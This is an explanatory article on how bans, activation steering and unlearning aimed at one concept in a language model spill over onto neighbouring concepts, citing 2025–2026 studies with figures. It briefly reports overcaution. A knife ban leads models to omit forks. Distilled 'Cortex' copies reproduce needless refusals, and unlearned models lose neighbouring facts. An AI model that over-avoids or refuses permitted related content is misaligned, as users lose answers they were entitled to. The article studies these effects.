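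Banning all cities instead of naming Paris, as Rana suggests, would also cause over-avoidance by forbidding Lyon and Marseille, which the user may have wanted.

### Measuring the neighbours' activations

All of this evidence comes from outputs. The experiments on prompts measured activations for the forbidden concept, but none measured them for related concepts that the prompt did not forbid. It is therefore unknown whether telling a model to avoid knives changes how strongly it represents forks.

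To test whether suppressing a concept distorts nearby ones, researchers could write one description of a kitchen that mentions neither knives nor forks, and run it through a model as the answer to several prompts. One prompt would forbid mentioning knives, one would mention knives without an instruction, one would forbid mentioning flowers, and one would do none of these. The researchers would then measure how strongly the model represents forks, spoons, chopping and cutting boards at each token of the answer.

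A test of whether suppressing one concept distorts nearby ones would have to allow for overlap between the concept vectors. Suppose a model is told to avoid knives, and its vectors for forks and knives have a cosine of 0.4. If the instruction lowers the activation by 1 unit along the knife vector, the fork reading falls by 0.4 even if nothing specific to forks has changed. Removing the knife direction from the fork vector before taking the reading would prevent this.

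If the model's representation of forks were still weaker under the knife ban than under both a bare mention of knives and a ban on flowers, the suppression would have spread to forks. If it were stronger, the model would be preparing to write about forks instead of knives. If it stayed the same and forks disappeared only from freely written answers, the over-avoidance would arise when the model chooses its words.

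### Why steering spreads to other behaviour

Steering one concept can also affect neighbouring concepts whose vectors overlap with its own. If two concept vectors have a cosine of c, projecting out one leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the other's reading. The neighbour keeps 91% of its reading at a cosine of 0.3, 64% at 0.6 and 19% at 0.9.

This explanation predicts less than one might expect. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models along directions for about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness, and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. The median side effect was 0.20–0.25 points, while random directions changed the scores by about 0.007.

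Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. It can't explain all of the variation, because the cosine between two vectors is the same whichever one comes first, while the side effects often depended on which behaviour was steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18–26% had opposite signs like this.

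A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation. Many apparent links between behaviours may therefore arise because steering makes the whole answer more elaborate or more terse. Later layers also transform the added vector. Ong and colleagues estimated that transformation from unsteered text and used it to predict correctly, in 68–78% of cases, whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken the other behaviour.

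The exact figures for behaviours such as thoroughness may not apply to topics such as knives. The vectors for knives and forks probably overlap more than those for most pairs of behaviours. If so, shared directions would explain more of the damage.

A broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), also favours prompting, though it tested adding concepts instead of suppressing them. It evaluated 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. No form of activation steering added a concept to the answers more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects overall. The study measured side effects on fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, bias and refusals, but not on closely related concepts.

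### Why unlearning damages related knowledge

Unlearning affects neighbours because the same weights serve many facts. Linear regression shows this in its simplest form. The model predicts w · x for an example x, and one step of gradient ascent on a forgotten example x_f changes the weights by ηe x_f, where η is the step size and e is the current error. The prediction for a retained example x_q then changes by

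ηe (x_f · x_q)

so the damage depends on how much the two examples overlap. With invented numbers, let knives be (3, 1), forks (2, 2) and clouds (−1, 3). The dot product of knives with themselves is 10, with forks 8 and with clouds 0. A step that moves the prediction for knives by 10 units also moves the prediction for forks by 8 and leaves clouds alone.

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) derives an exact formula for the damage in this setting, measured against a model retrained without the forgotten example. This is the right comparison because a model never trained on text about knives might also be less accurate about forks.

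In language models, the damage from unlearning decreases with distance from the unlearned text, but it doesn't reach zero. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and ran unlearning separately on 100 sets of 50 passages. The table shows the results of gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, with accuracy measured by multiple-choice questions about the passages.

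| Passages tested | Increase in perplexity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 5.20 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.80 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.42 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on the same topic and by 2.9 on the other topics, so most of the loss on related passages looks like general damage to the model. With NPO and another method, both gentler than gradient ascent, perplexity on the forgotten passages rose by a factor of at most 1.65. The three groups came in the same order for every method and both models that Su and colleagues tested.

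The damage unlearning does to other concepts depends on how close they are to the target in the model's activations, as well as in topic. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that performance fell more on retained examples whose activations were nearer to those of the examples being forgotten. It proposes repeating these vulnerable examples more often during unlearning to protect them. *AUVIC* (2025) found a similar pattern in a model that also processes images. Using gradient ascent to make the model forget Donald Trump also made it worse at recognising Joe Biden and Boris Johnson, while its recognition of Taylor Swift was largely unaffected.

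### What remains after the ban ends

Deleting a prohibition from the prompt makes the model willing to discuss neighbouring concepts again, and steering lasts only while software is changing the activations. A change to the weights applies to every later conversation, whatever the prompt contains.

In *Cortex*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts telling models to refuse questions about particular subjects, then trained copies of the models to behave the same way without the prompt, so a user could no longer undo the refusals by deleting it. On GPT-OSS-20B, the trained copies reproduced 97–100% of the prompt's effect. Across three models, scores on neighbouring facts fell by roughly 9–20 points out of 100, while accuracy on a reasoning test fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Some of the loss may have come from the prompts themselves, because the copies were trained to imitate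 the prompted models' answers, including any needless refusals.

Putting the forgotten facts in the prompt may not fully compensate for unlearning. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) tested three unlearning methods on Gemma 2B and found that all of them made the model worse at using forgotten facts supplied in the prompt. Someone who pasted in a biography of an author the model had been made to forget could therefore get poor answers about that biography.

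A prompt's distortions can persist after the prompt is deleted, because the text the model wrote under it remains in the conversation. If a ban on knives also led the model to leave forks out of a kitchen description, the model may copy that omission in its next answer, even without the ban. If a company later trains a model on such answers, the training can build the omission into the model's weights. OpenAI's models probably picked up their habit of mentioning goblins in a similar way, from text that earlier models had written.
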